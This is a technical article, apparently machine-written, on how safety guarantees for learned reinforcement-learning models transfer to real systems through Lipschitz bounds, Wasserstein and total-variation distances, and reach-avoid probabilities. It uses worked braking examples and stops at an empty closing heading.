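# Discontinuous safety indicators and their Lipschitz surrogates: signed distance, eroded margins and smoothed indicators

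## How a Lipschitz bound carries a guarantee from a learned model to the real system

Safety proofs in control engineering and reinforcement learning (the training of a decision rule by reward and penalty) usually concern a model of a system, but the harm they should rule out would happen on the real system. A transfer bound is an inequality that connects the two by limiting how far a quantity computed on the model can differ from its real value. Many such bounds hold for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in their input. However, safety properties tend to be yes-or-no matters, such as whether a vehicle hits a wall. The function that records the outcome as 1 or 0, called its indicator, jumps between the two values and so is not Lipschitz. Researchers therefore often replace the indicator with a continuous function, such as the distance to the unsafe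 set (the states the system must never enter). Each replacement gives a guarantee somewhat different from the original one.

Most of these models are learned. The usual procedure, described in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022), is to record many transitions of the real system, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and to fit a function that predicts the next state from the state and action. When there are only a few states, this means counting how often each next state occurred. With continuous states, a neural network usually replaces the table of counts, and its predictions always differ somewhat from the real system.

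Engineers use such a model to check a policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), a program can formally verify the policy's behaviour on a simplified learned model, and error bounds then extend the result to the original system. Engineers also use models to build shields, components that monitor the actions a policy proposes and override those that would lead to a violation. A classical shield, as *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes it, needs a safety specification in temporal logic and a model of the environment that covers whatever matters for planning ahead. Later shields can use a learned model, as in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), which gives probabilistic guarantees.

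Suppose the check succeeds, and the policy's expected cost on the learned model is 0.1. Its expected cost on the real system is 0.1 plus some discrepancy, which the check does not limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies policies trained across many randomised simulators and finds that a policy can satisfy its safety constraint on average in simulation but break it on the real robot, because the average underestimates the real cost. Making the model more accurate helps only if the cost is not too sensitive to the remaining error. A transfer bound therefore combines a distance between the learned model and the real system with a limit on how fast the quantity of interest can change.

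A Lipschitz bound is the common way to carry over a guarantee when states are continuous, and it needs only a few definitions, but there are other methods. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate, which lets it prove its shield sound for the unknown real system. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) designs a policy on a reduced model and gives a lower bound on the probability that the full system stays safe up to a fixed time. This bound tightens as the system's inner controller tracks its commands more closely.

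### Lipschitz functions, couplings and two Wasserstein distances

A function f is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of inputs x and y, where d is the distance between inputs. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f, which Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write as the supremum, over all pairs of inputs, of the change in output divided by the change in input. For example, f(x) = 3x + 1 has Lipschitz constant 3, so raising the input from 2 to 2.1 raises the output from 7 to 7.3. A continuous function need not be Lipschitz. The square root is continuous between 0 and 1, but it rises by 0.01 between 0 and 0.0001, a hundred times the change in input, and the ratio grows without limit closer to zero.

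Both the model and the real system are usually random, so we compare their probability distributions, using a coupling. A coupling of distributions P and Q is a joint distribution of two quantities X and Y in which X on its own has distribution P and Y on its own has distribution Q. Suppose a model predicts that a robot stops 0.4 m or 0.6 m from an obstacle, with equal probability, and the real robot stops at 0.3 m or 0.5 m, also with equal probability. One coupling pairs 0.4 with 0.3 and 0.6 with 0.5, so the paired values always differ by 0.1 m. Another pairs 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.3, and the average difference is 0.2 m. Drawing the two stopping distances independently is also a coupling, with an average difference of 0.15 m.

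The Wasserstein distance W1 is the least average distance between partners that couplings allow:

W1(P, Q) = inf E d(X, Y), over all couplings (X, Y) of P and Q.

For the robot it is 0.1 m. People often picture each distribution as a heap of earth, and W1 as the average distance the earth has to travel to turn one heap into the other.

W1 averages the distance that probability mass moves between two distributions, so it can be small even when some of the mass moves far. W-infinity uses the largest distance instead, and *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) describes it as the "minimal longest transportation" between the distributions. Suppose a vehicle in the model always stops 10 m short of a wall, while the real vehicle does so 99 times in 100 and otherwise stops at 0 m. Then W1 is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 m, while W-infinity is 10 m. W1 never exceeds W-infinity, because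 an average can't exceed its largest term.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives an equivalent definition of W-infinity in terms of events, as the smallest δ (strictly, the infimum) for which P(A) ≤ Q(A enlarged by δ) for every set A. The enlarged set includes A and all points within δ of it. With W-infinity equal to 0.05, for instance, the model's probability of a value between 0 and 1 is at most the real probability of a value between −0.05 and 1.05. W-infinity gives this stronger control but is less convenient to compute than a single linear transport problem, according to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), which also describes it as natural where every sample must stay within a prescribed radius.

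The points can also be whole trajectories, given a distance between trajectories. The usual choice is the largest deviation over time, so two runs that agree everywhere except at one moment, when they are 0.3 m apart, are at distance 0.3 m. *Stability of Differential Stochastic Variational Inequalities with History-Dependent Responses and Transfer Learning* (2026) defines W1 in this way for the random input paths that drive a source and a target environment, by coupling the paths and averaging the largest deviation within each pair. The choice of distance determines which functions of a trajectory have a small Lipschitz constant. With the largest deviation as the distance, the smallest gap to an obstacle over a run has constant 1, because shifting every position by at most 0.1 m changes the smallest gap by at most 0.1 m, while the sum of the gaps over 100 time steps has constant 100.

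### The basic transfer bound

Let P be the distribution of an outcome on the learned model, Q its distribution on the real system, and f a function with Lipschitz constant L. Take any coupling (X, Y) of the two. The expectation of f(X) depends on P alone and that of f(Y) on Q alone, so pairing the outcomes changes neither, and

|E_P f − E_Q f| = |E (f(X) − f(Y))| ≤ E |f(X) − f(Y)| ≤ L · E d(X, Y).

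The last step applies the Lipschitz condition inside every pair. The inequality holds for all couplings, including those that bring the average distance down as far as it will go, and therefore

|E_P f − E_Q f| ≤ L · W1(P, Q).

A safety argument requires only one side of this basic transfer bound, namely that the real expected cost is at most the expected cost on the model plus L · W1. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the theory of judging decisions by the worst distribution in a family of candidates, and the bound applies directly in that setting. If the real distribution is known only to lie within ε of P in W1, then E_P f + L · ε is an upper bound on the expected cost under every distribution it could be.

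Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality completes the picture:

W1(P, Q) = sup (E_P f − E_Q f), over all f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The derivation above proves one half of the duality, that the expectations of any function f with Lipschitz constant 1 under the two distributions differ by at most W1. By the other half, we can choose such an f to make the difference as close to W1 as we like. So we cannot improve the basic bound for Lipschitz functions in general without further facts about f or the two distributions. Duality also means that W1 is at most 0.05 exactly when the expectations of every function with constant 1 agree to within 0.05. This guarantee does not cover indicators, because they are discontinuous.

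Despite this limitation, W1 is useful because it accounts for how far apart outcomes are, as an example from Asadi and colleagues shows. The real environment shifts the state by +c1 or −c1 at random, and the model shifts it by +c2 or −c2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, is infinite unless c1 and c2 are equal. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to one event, reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the distributions have no outcomes in common, however close those outcomes are. W1 is |c1 − c2|, so it shrinks as the model's shift approaches the real one, as a measure of model error should. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024) add in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* that a model estimated from samples converges to the truth in W1 under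 mild conditions, but may not converge in total variation however much data there is.

### Where current theory asks for a Lipschitz cost

A policy makes a sequence of decisions, and the standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a cost c(x, u) for taking action u in state x, and a transition kernel, which gives the distribution of the next state for each state and action. A discount factor β below 1 weights a cost t steps ahead by β to the power t. Zhou and colleagues compare a real MDP with an approximate one. They call an MDP Wasserstein regular if, besides some technical conditions on its states, actions and transitions, it meets these:

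- The cost is non-negative, bounded and continuous, and for each action it is Lipschitz in the state, with constant L_c.
- The kernel is Lipschitz in W1: under the same action, the next-state distributions from x and from y are at most L_T · d(x, y) apart.
- The product β · L_T is below 1.

A system whose next position is 0.8 times the present one plus independent noise has L_T = 0.8, for example.

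Together the conditions make the optimal value function (the least expected discounted cost from each starting state) Lipschitz, with constant at most L_c / (1 − β · L_T). We can compute this function by starting from zero and repeatedly replacing the current estimate v with a new one, whose value at each state is the minimum over actions of the immediate cost plus β times the expected v at the next state. If v has constant K, the basic bound applied to the next-state distributions from x and y shows that the expected v differs by at most K · L_T · d(x, y), so the new estimate has constant at most L_c + β · L_T · K. Repeating the step builds up the series L_c · (1 + β · L_T + (β · L_T)² + …), which converges by the third condition.

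Once the value function is Lipschitz, one-step model error translates into an error in total cost. Write W for the largest W1 distance, over all states and actions, between the next-state distributions of the learned model and those of the real system. Zhou and colleagues mainly want to know how much worse than optimal a policy does when it was optimal for the model and then runs on the real system. Safety calls for a different comparison, between the cost of that policy on the model and its cost in reality, and their proof contains it as an intermediate step. If the learned model is itself Wasserstein regular, with kernel constant L_S, and the cost function is the same on both sides, the two costs differ by at most

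β · L_c · W / ((1 − β)(1 − β · L_S)).

With β = 0.9, L_c = 1, L_S = 0.5 and W = 0.05 this comes to about 0.82. If the cost per step never exceeds 1, the discounted total never exceeds 10, so an error of 0.82 is informative though hardly negligible. (The figure depends heavily on the constants, and error can grow quickly over many steps.)

Only the first condition concerns the safety cost; the other two concern the dynamics and don't depend on how safety is scored. For the theory to apply, the cost must therefore be non-negative, bounded, continuous, and Lipschitz in the state for every action. A cost proportional to how far a vehicle intrudes into a one-metre buffer before a wall, capped at 1, meets these requirements with Lipschitz constant 1 if the state records position in metres. A cost of 1 on contact and 0 otherwise is non-negative and bounded, but neither continuous nor Lipschitz.

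Other results apply the Lipschitz assumption to different quantities. Asadi and colleagues assume a Lipschitz reward to bound value error. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same assumption and shows that the total rewards differ by at most L · W1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and W1 is taken between the distributions of states and actions that the two systems visit. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) assumes that a policy's expected safety cost is Lipschitz in the parameters that describe the environment. If the cost is limited to d in training, the real cost is then at most d plus L times the expected error in estimating those parameters. Because this assumption applies to the expected cost as a whole, it already includes much of what a transfer bound would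 otherwise have to establish.

The same goes for SPiDR. Its bound on the real safety cost is the average simulated cost plus a penalty. The penalty is the W1 mismatch in next-state distributions multiplied by γ · L / (1 − γ), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's expected future cost on the real system. Nobody has access to that system during training, and As and colleagues acknowledge that both L and the mismatch are unknown in advance. In their place, they use the disagreement among an ensemble of simulators, scaled by a tunable factor. The method satisfied its constraints on two real robotic platforms, which is good evidence that the penalty works in practice but does not test the Lipschitz assumption. That assumption deserves a test, because the paper gives collisions with obstacles as an example of what the cost may represent.

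### A vehicle that brakes before a wall

One small example is enough to follow the numbers from here on. A vehicle brakes before a wall, and D is the final gap between them in metres. On the learned model D has a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The real vehicle brakes slightly less well: its gap is 0.05 m shorter in every run, so D is normal with mean 0.45 and the same standard deviation. Collision means that D is at or below 0. (A negative D stands for how far past the wall's position the vehicle would have gone had the wall not been there.)

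The Wasserstein distances W1 and W-infinity between these distributions are both 0.05 m. Neither can be larger, because pairing each model run with the real run that stops 0.05 m further on gives a coupling whose partners are exactly 0.05 m apart. By duality, W1 cannot be smaller, because the function f(D) = D has Lipschitz constant 1 and its means under the two distributions differ by 0.05 m. W-infinity cannot be smaller either, because it is at least as large as W1.

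The probability of collision is 0.0062 on the model and 0.0122 in reality, or about one run in 161 against one in 82.

Now suppose an engineer knows the model's distribution and knows that W1 is at most 0.05, and nothing more about the real vehicle. For the mean gap the basic bound applies with L = 1:

|0.5 − E D| ≤ 1 × 0.05,

where E D is the real mean gap. The engineer can guarantee a mean gap of at least 0.45 m, and 0.45 m is what the real vehicle achieves, so the bound loses nothing. Measuring the gap in centimetres while leaving W1 in metres would make the constant 100 and the allowance 5 cm, the same guarantee in other units.

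The bound is looser for other functions of the gap D. One example is the shortfall below 0.3 m, which is 0.3 − D when D is under 0.3 and zero otherwise. Its Lipschitz constant is also 1. The mean shortfall is 0.017 m on the model, so the bound guarantees a mean of at most 0.067 m on the real system, where the actual mean is 0.026 m.

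## Why the indicator of an unsafe set breaks the bound

The basic transfer bound multiplies W1 by a Lipschitz constant L, but the indicator of an unsafe set has no such constant. If an unsafe state and a safe state are a distance d apart, the indicator is 1 at the first and 0 at the second, so the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is 1/d. The state halfway between them is either safe or unsafe, so we can pair it with whichever of the two original states is the opposite. The new pair is d/2 apart, which doubles the ratio. If the first pair is 1 m apart, ten halvings give a pair about 1 mm apart, with a ratio of 1,024 per metre. With enough halvings, the ratio exceeds any finite L.

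(The argument needs the halfway state to exist. On a grid of states 10 cm apart the halving stops, and the ratio never exceeds 10 per metre.)

The indicator has no Lipschitz constant, so the basic bound does not apply to the probability of collision. Replacing L · W1 with the square root of W1, or with any other expression that shrinks to zero along with W1, does not help. Suppose the model stops 1 mm short of the wall in every run and the real vehicle stops 1 mm past it. Two fixed outcomes allow only one coupling, so W1 and W-infinity are both 2 mm. The basic bound is exact for the mean gap, since it guarantees at least −1 mm and the real gap is −1 mm. But the probability of collision is 0 on the model and 1 in reality. If both distances are 1 micrometre instead, W1 falls to 2 micrometres and the probabilities are still 0 and 1.

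Random systems are less extreme, but a small W1 alone still allows a large difference in the probability of collision. In the braking example, the engineer knows the distribution of the model's gap and knows that W1 is at most 0.05 m. In the worst case consistent with this, the real vehicle hits the wall in every run where the model stops within about 0.34 m of it, which uses up the full 0.05 m. The probability of collision is then about 0.22, compared with 0.0062 for the model and 0.0122 for the actual vehicle. Calculating the 0.22 requires knowing how much probability the model puts near the wall, which W1 does not provide.

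### What weak convergence still gives

If the engineer keeps improving the model so that W1 tends to zero, the basic bound implies that the expectation of every bounded Lipschitz function converges to its real value. This is equivalent to weak convergence, which is usually defined with bounded continuous functions. The portmanteau theorem extends this convergence to some indicators: the probability of a set also converges if the set's boundary has probability zero under the limiting distribution, which here is the distribution of the real system. In the braking example, the real vehicle's gap is normally distributed and therefore equals exactly 0 with probability zero, so the models' collision probabilities converge to the real value of 0.0122.

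We can't drop the condition on the boundary. If the real vehicle always stops just touching the wall, and the n-th model stops 1/n m short of it, W1 tends to zero, but the collision probability is 0 in every model and 1 in reality. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, builds a similar case by changing the requirement instead of the model. The signal is constant at the number e (about 2.718), and each requirement is to stay below a threshold slightly above e. The signal meets all of these requirements, with a margin that shrinks as the thresholds fall towards e, but it fails the limiting requirement to stay below e. Renganathan's theorem on the convergence of satisfaction probabilities therefore assumes that the limiting margin equals zero with probability zero.

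The portmanteau theorem also has one-sided versions that need no such condition. If the unsafe set includes its boundary, so that touching counts as a collision, the models' collision probabilities cannot exceed the real one in the limit. This is the wrong direction for safety, because the models' probabilities can still be too low, as they are for the vehicle that touches the wall. If the unsafe set excludes its boundary, so that touching is harmless, the inequality reverses and the models' probabilities cannot fall below the real one in the limit.

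Even where the collision probabilities converge, the theorem gives no rate. In the earlier example, the real vehicle always stops 1 mm past the wall. It never stops exactly at the wall, so the condition holds, and the collision probabilities of increasingly accurate models converge to 1. But a model with a W1 error of 2 mm can still give a probability of 0, and one with an error of 0.5 mm can give only about 0.5, by stopping just short of the wall in nearly half of its runs. If the real vehicle stops a micrometre past the wall, a model with an error of just 2 micrometres can give 0. However small the model's error, some real system satisfies the condition and still makes the model's collision probability completely wrong. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a single model with a known error, which is what an engineer has.

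### State, trajectory and starting point

Discussions of this problem often run together three functions that take different inputs:

- The state indicator takes a single state and is 1 if that state is unsafe.
- The event indicator takes a whole trajectory. For plain avoidance it is 1 if any state along the way is unsafe, so it is the largest value of the state indicator over the run.
- The safety probability takes a starting state and is the chance that a run from there stays out of the unsafe set. The reach-avoid probability is its counterpart for runs that must also reach a target.

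The state indicator and the event indicator take only the values 0 and 1, so they must jump from one to the other. If we measure the distance between trajectories by their largest deviation, a run that just touches the unsafe set and a run that passes 1 mm outside it can be only 1 mm apart, yet their event indicators are 1 and 0. A small W1 distance between two distributions of whole trajectories therefore doesn't guarantee that their probabilities of touching the unsafe set are close.

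A safety probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and averaging over the noise may smooth out the indicator's jump. This matters for step-by-step arguments like that of Zhou and colleagues, which apply the basic bound to the expected future cost as a function of the next state. These arguments depend on whether the probability jumps when the starting state moves, which cannot be inferred from the jumps in the indicators.

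Researchers normally define the reach-avoid probability with indicators. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) uses one indicator for the target and one for the states to avoid, in a black-box system that can only be sampled. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) follows an older formulation as an exit-time problem. The system runs until it enters the target or the avoid set, or until time is up, and the payoff is a discontinuous function of its final state. A discontinuous payoff can still have a continuous expectation, so we have to examine how the probability is computed.

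### The reach-avoid recursion

Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, treat systems that move in discrete steps. Write S for the safe set, G for the target (a part of S), and S∖G for the safe states outside the target. Over a horizon of N steps, the event indicator of success is a sum of products of state indicators:

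Σ (j = 0 to N) of 1_{S∖G}(x_0) · … · 1_{S∖G}(x_{j−1}) · 1_G(x_j).

At most one term equals 1. It belongs to the first visit to the target, and it survives only if every earlier state was safe. The reach-avoid probability is the expectation of the sum, and we can compute its largest achievable value backwards from the end:

V_N(x) = 1_G(x),

V_k(x) = 1_G(x) + 1_{S∖G}(x) · max over u of E[V_{k+1}(x′) | x, u],

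where x′ is the next state after action u. For a fixed policy the maximum drops out.

The recursion here multiplies the expected future value by an indicator, whereas the recursion for discounted costs adds the expected future cost to the immediate cost. Even if the expected future value varies smoothly with x, the indicator cuts it to zero at the edge of the safe set. V_k is 1 on the target G, 0 outside the safe set S, and equal to the expected future value on S∖G. Kariotoglou and colleagues assume that the probability of moving into any given set varies continuously with the state and the action, and prove that V_k is then continuous on S∖G. Over the whole state space it is only piecewise continuous. At a point on the edge of S, V_k jumps by the probability of success from that point if we count the point itself as safe.

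The problem remains when costs are added instead of multiplied, if the cost is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. Under the same assumption on the transitions, the expected future cost varies continuously but the immediate cost jumps by 1, so their sum jumps by 1. With this cost, the Lipschitz assumption behind SPiDR's safety bound would be false.

The jump also causes trouble for certificates. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, studies barrier functions, which prove a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability by satisfying certain inequalities. Earlier work had shown that a suitable barrier function exists whenever the true probability exceeds the required threshold from every initial state, but that function may be discontinuous. Continuous functions cannot follow it closely everywhere, because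 near a jump of height h any continuous function is off by about h/2 or more. Xue's solution is to stay below the jump. If v is the discontinuous barrier function, the function

w(x) = inf over y of (v(y) + j · |x − y|)

never exceeds v and has Lipschitz constant at most j. As j grows, w rises towards v. Provided that the noise does not concentrate the next state on very small sets, Xue shows that w, shifted down by a constant, eventually satisfies a slightly different set of inequalities that certifies the same threshold. This works because a certificate only has to bound the probability from one side. Upper bounds can be continuous as well: Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization*, build theirs from sums of Gaussian bumps, and a single bump, if it is tall enough, already covers the indicator of any bounded set.

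### Two cases with exact answers

Take a state that must stay at or above a level L, now and after one step, and let the next state be the present one plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The safety probability is

0 for x below L, and Φ((x − L)/σ) for x at or above L,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At x = L this is Φ(0) = 1/2, so the probability jumps from 0 to 1/2 at the boundary. Above L it is smooth, with a slope of at most 0.4/σ. If σ is 0.2 m, moving the start by 1 cm within the safe set changes the probability by at most two percentage points.

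The jump comes from checking the present state. For a single step we can drop this check, since an engineer can see whether the vehicle has already hit the wall. The probability of being safe after the step is then Φ((x − L)/σ) for every x, which has no jump. With two steps, we still have to check the state after the first step, because it is the starting state for the second. The recursion therefore averages a function with a jump over the distribution of that state, and the basic bound does not cover such a function.

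More steps make the jump smaller. A run that starts exactly at L has probability 1/2 of being at or above L after the first step. If it is, it has on average a 3/4 chance of still being there after the second, so it survives both steps with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The probability of surviving N steps is the binomial coefficient "2N choose N" divided by 4^N, or roughly 1/√(πN), which is 0.18 for 10 steps and 0.056 for 100. The noise level σ does not appear in this formula, so stronger noise flattens the curve inside the safe set but does not change the jump.

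If we divide a fixed time T into more and more steps, each with correspondingly less noise, the process approaches Brownian motion and the jump shrinks to nothing. Let σ now be the noise strength per square root of time, so that σ√T is the standard deviation of the displacement after time T. The probability that a Brownian motion started at x stays at or above L throughout is, as Renganathan derives,

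2Φ((x − L)/(σ√T)) − 1 for x at or above L, and 0 below it.

The derivation uses the reflection principle. Once a path has reached L, it is as likely to finish below L as above it, so the chance of reaching L is 2(1 − Φ((x − L)/(σ√T))), twice the chance of finishing below it. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

At x = L the formula gives 0, which matches the value just below L, so there is no jump. A Brownian path that starts at L immediately drops below it with probability 1, so a start on the boundary is as certain to fail as one beyond it. In the discrete case, a system that starts at L has an even chance of being above L at the next check.

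The Brownian probability is even Lipschitz. Its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope, about 0.8/(σ√T) at L, which grows without limit as the noise shrinks. The table shows the effect of moving the start from L to 2 mm above it.

| σ√T | Steepest slope | Lipschitz bound on the change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 4 per metre | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1 cm | 80 per metre | 0.16 | 0.16 |
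| 1 mm | 798 per metre | 1.6 | 0.95 |

The bound in the last row exceeds 1, so it is useless even though the function is continuous. As σ√T tends to zero, the curve approaches the noiseless system's step from 0 to 1.

### When there is a jump, a steep slope or neither

In discrete time, with transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state, the safety probability jumps at a point on the edge of the safe set exactly when a system allowed to continue from that point would have a positive chance of success. With Gaussian noise and a safe set of positive volume, it jumps at every point on the edge. A reach-avoid probability also jumps to 1 at the edge of the target, unless success from just outside the target is already certain.

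When transition probabilities do not vary continuously, jumps in the survival probability can also appear well inside the safe set. If the Gaussian noise is replaced by a coin toss that moves the state up or down by 10 cm, a start 10.1 cm above L is certain to survive one step, while a start 9.9 cm above L survives with probability 1/2. Without noise, jumps can appear even further from the boundary. For a vehicle driving in a straight line near the edge of a round pillar 50 m ahead, a sideways shift of 1 mm at the start can determine whether it hits the pillar.

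For continuous time, Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros (2012), in *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions*, give two conditions under which paths that touch the boundary without entering the set have probability zero. The noise must act in every direction with at least some fixed strength, and the set whose entry ends the run must satisfy an interior cone condition, meaning that every point of the set or its boundary is the tip of a small cone inside the set. A spike that thins out too quickly towards its tip fails this second condition. When both conditions hold, the time of entry changes continuously with the starting state, with probability 1. Noise of this kind would rule out the grazing paths in the pillar example. But the conditions do not prevent a steep slope, since the Brownian example meets both for every positive σ, including the 1 mm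 row of the table.

The slope is harmless when the noise that builds up over the horizon is large compared with the model error, as in the 20 cm row. It is also harmless in discrete time with smooth noise if the start is far enough from the boundary. In the one-step Gaussian case, for example, the slope is at most 0.054/σ for starts at least 2σ above L, and a small shift cannot reach the jump at L. For longer runs, starting far from the boundary is not enough, because later states can drift back to it and the recursion evaluates the probability there too.

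## Keeping the indicator: total variation, discrete states and smooth noise

Replacing the indicator with a continuous function changes the safety property. To avoid this, we can keep the indicator and compare the two systems with a stricter distance than W1.

One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

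If the distributions have densities p and q, TV equals half the integral of |p − q|. Collision is one of the events A, so the real probability of collision is at most the model's probability plus TV. The same bound holds for every other event, so the unsafe set can be as complicated as we like and we don't have to add a margin around it.

In the braking example, the gaps have normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means 0.05 m apart. The total variation distance between two such distributions is 2Φ(0.05/(2σ)) − 1, which is 0.0995 for σ = 0.2 m. The collision probability is therefore guaranteed to be at most 0.0062 + 0.0995, or about 0.106. This is well above the real probability of 0.0122, but about half the bound of 0.22 that a W1 of 0.05 m gives. The bound is loose because TV is the largest difference in probability over all events. Here the largest difference is for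 the event that the gap is below 0.475 m, halfway between the means, which has probability 0.45 on the model and 0.55 in reality. The collision probabilities differ by only 0.006.

### A distance that ignores how far apart states are

Total variation (TV) is the Wasserstein distance under the discrete metric, which puts two states at distance 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ. The average distance between two coupled states is then the probability that they differ, and the minimum of this probability over all couplings is TV. Every indicator has Lipschitz constant at most 1 under this metric, because its value changes by at most 1 between distinct states, which are always at distance 1. The basic transfer bound therefore applies with L = 1 and TV in place of W1. It covers any function with values between 0 and 1, including safety probabilities that jump.

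This also gives a bound for whole runs. Suppose that from every state and under every action, the next-state distributions of the learned model and the real system are within τ of each other in total variation. Start both systems in the same state and couple them so that, as long as they agree, their next states coincide with probability at least 1 − τ. After N steps the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − τ)^N. The probabilities of any event over the run, such as a collision at some point along the way, therefore differ by at most

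1 − (1 − τ)^N, which is at most N · τ.

For τ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.095. It does not depend on a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, because two runs count as different once they separate, regardless of how fast they drift apart afterwards.

The discrete metric treats an error of 1 mm like an error of 1 km. If two deterministic systems differ at all, the TV between their outcomes is 1 and the bound is useless. Noise helps only if it is large compared with the model error. The table keeps the 5 cm error from the braking example and reduces the noise.

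| Standard deviation of the gap | TV | Real collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.0995 | 0.0122 |
| 10 cm | 0.197 | 0.0000034 |
| 5 cm | 0.383 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 1 cm | 0.988 | practically 0 |

The vehicle becomes safer down the table, while the guarantee becomes worse.

Even a small change to the form of the noise can make TV jump to 1. Suppose a sensor rounds the real gap to the nearest millimetre. Rounding moves each outcome by at most 0.5 mm, so W-infinity is at most 0.5 mm. But the rounded gap is always a whole number of millimetres, and the unrounded gap is a whole number with probability 0, so TV is 1.

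### Learned models with discrete latent states

Total variation is better suited to a finite set of states, where there is often no natural notion of two states being nearly the same. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn a finite model of a continuous environment whose dynamics are unknown. They start from a policy that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm has already trained, run it, and fit a variational autoencoder (a neural network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs it) to the recorded runs. The result has three main parts:

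- an encoder φ, which maps each real state to a latent state, a short string of bits
- transition probabilities between latent states
- a simplified policy that chooses its actions from the latent state.

The simplified policy can run in both systems, since the encoder translates real states for it. A model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a finite model, can therefore verify the policy on the latent model.

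How well the result applies to the real environment depends on the transition loss L, which compares two distributions over the next latent state. For a given real state and action, the first distribution comes from letting the environment move to its next state and encoding that state. The second comes from encoding the original state and letting the latent model make the transition. L is the total variation distance between the two, averaged over the states and actions that the simplified policy visits in the real environment in the long run.

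Delgrange and colleagues bound the error in discounted reachability, which weights the event of reaching a set by γ^t if it happens after t steps. It equals the ordinary reachability probability in the limit as γ tends to 1. On average over the visited states and actions, its values in the real environment and the latent model differ by at most

γ · L / (1 − γ).

The same bound holds for reaching a target while avoiding the unsafe set. Let Δ be the average difference between the two systems' values. Both values are 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe set. Elsewhere, each value is γ times the expected value at the next state. Errors in the latent model's distribution over the next latent state change this expectation by at most L on average, because values lie between 0 and 1. The two systems' values at the next state may also differ, by Δ on average, because in the long run the next state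 has the same distribution as the present one. So Δ ≤ γ · (L + Δ), and solving for Δ gives the bound.

The bound does not depend on the size of the state space or on any Lipschitz constant, but it multiplies the loss by a large factor. With γ = 0.99, which gives an event 100 steps ahead a weight of 0.37, the factor is 99, so L must be below about 0.01 for the bound to be informative. The bound also applies only to the average error. The error at an individual state can be as large as the average divided by that state's share of the visits, and a good policy rarely visits states next to the unsafe set.

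### What the experiments measured

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. Their latent models used 9 to 16 bits to encode each state, giving 512 to 65,536 states. The simplified policies eventually matched the returns of the originals. In most training runs, the estimated transition loss settled between 0.2 and 0.6.

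These losses are too high for a useful long-run safety guarantee. The bound is below 1 only if γ is less than 1/(1 + L), which is 0.83 for a loss of 0.2 and 0.63 for a loss of 0.6. Even at γ = 0.83, an event ten steps ahead has only about 16% of its full weight.

However, the true losses may be lower than the estimates. Computing L directly would require sampling the next state many times from the same real state, which an ordinary run does not allow. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on L, which is one minus the average probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that came next during the run. About 33,400 steps are enough to estimate this bound to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. But if two next latent states are equally likely and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, L is 0 and the upper bound is 0.5.

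Some loss is unavoidable when a finite model replaces a continuous system. For example, a vehicle that moves exactly 1 cm per step through cells 10 cm long stays in its cell on nine steps out of ten, so a latent model with the right average speed leaves the cell with probability 0.1 at each step. The real vehicle is certain to stay from nine of the ten positions in the cell, where TV is 0.1, and certain to leave from the last, where TV is 0.9. The average TV is 0.18, although the vehicle is deterministic and the model's average speed is right.

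Later work improves how these models are trained. The autoencoder's training objective uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a stand-in for the transition loss, so lowering the divergence does not necessarily lower the loss in the guarantee. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* puts the losses from the guarantee directly into the objective. It reports up to ten times faster training and generally better latent models, and uses them to verify how long a policy runs before it fails. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024), WAE-DQN learns the latent model and the policy together instead of starting from a finished policy.

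### Preserved labels and the boundary

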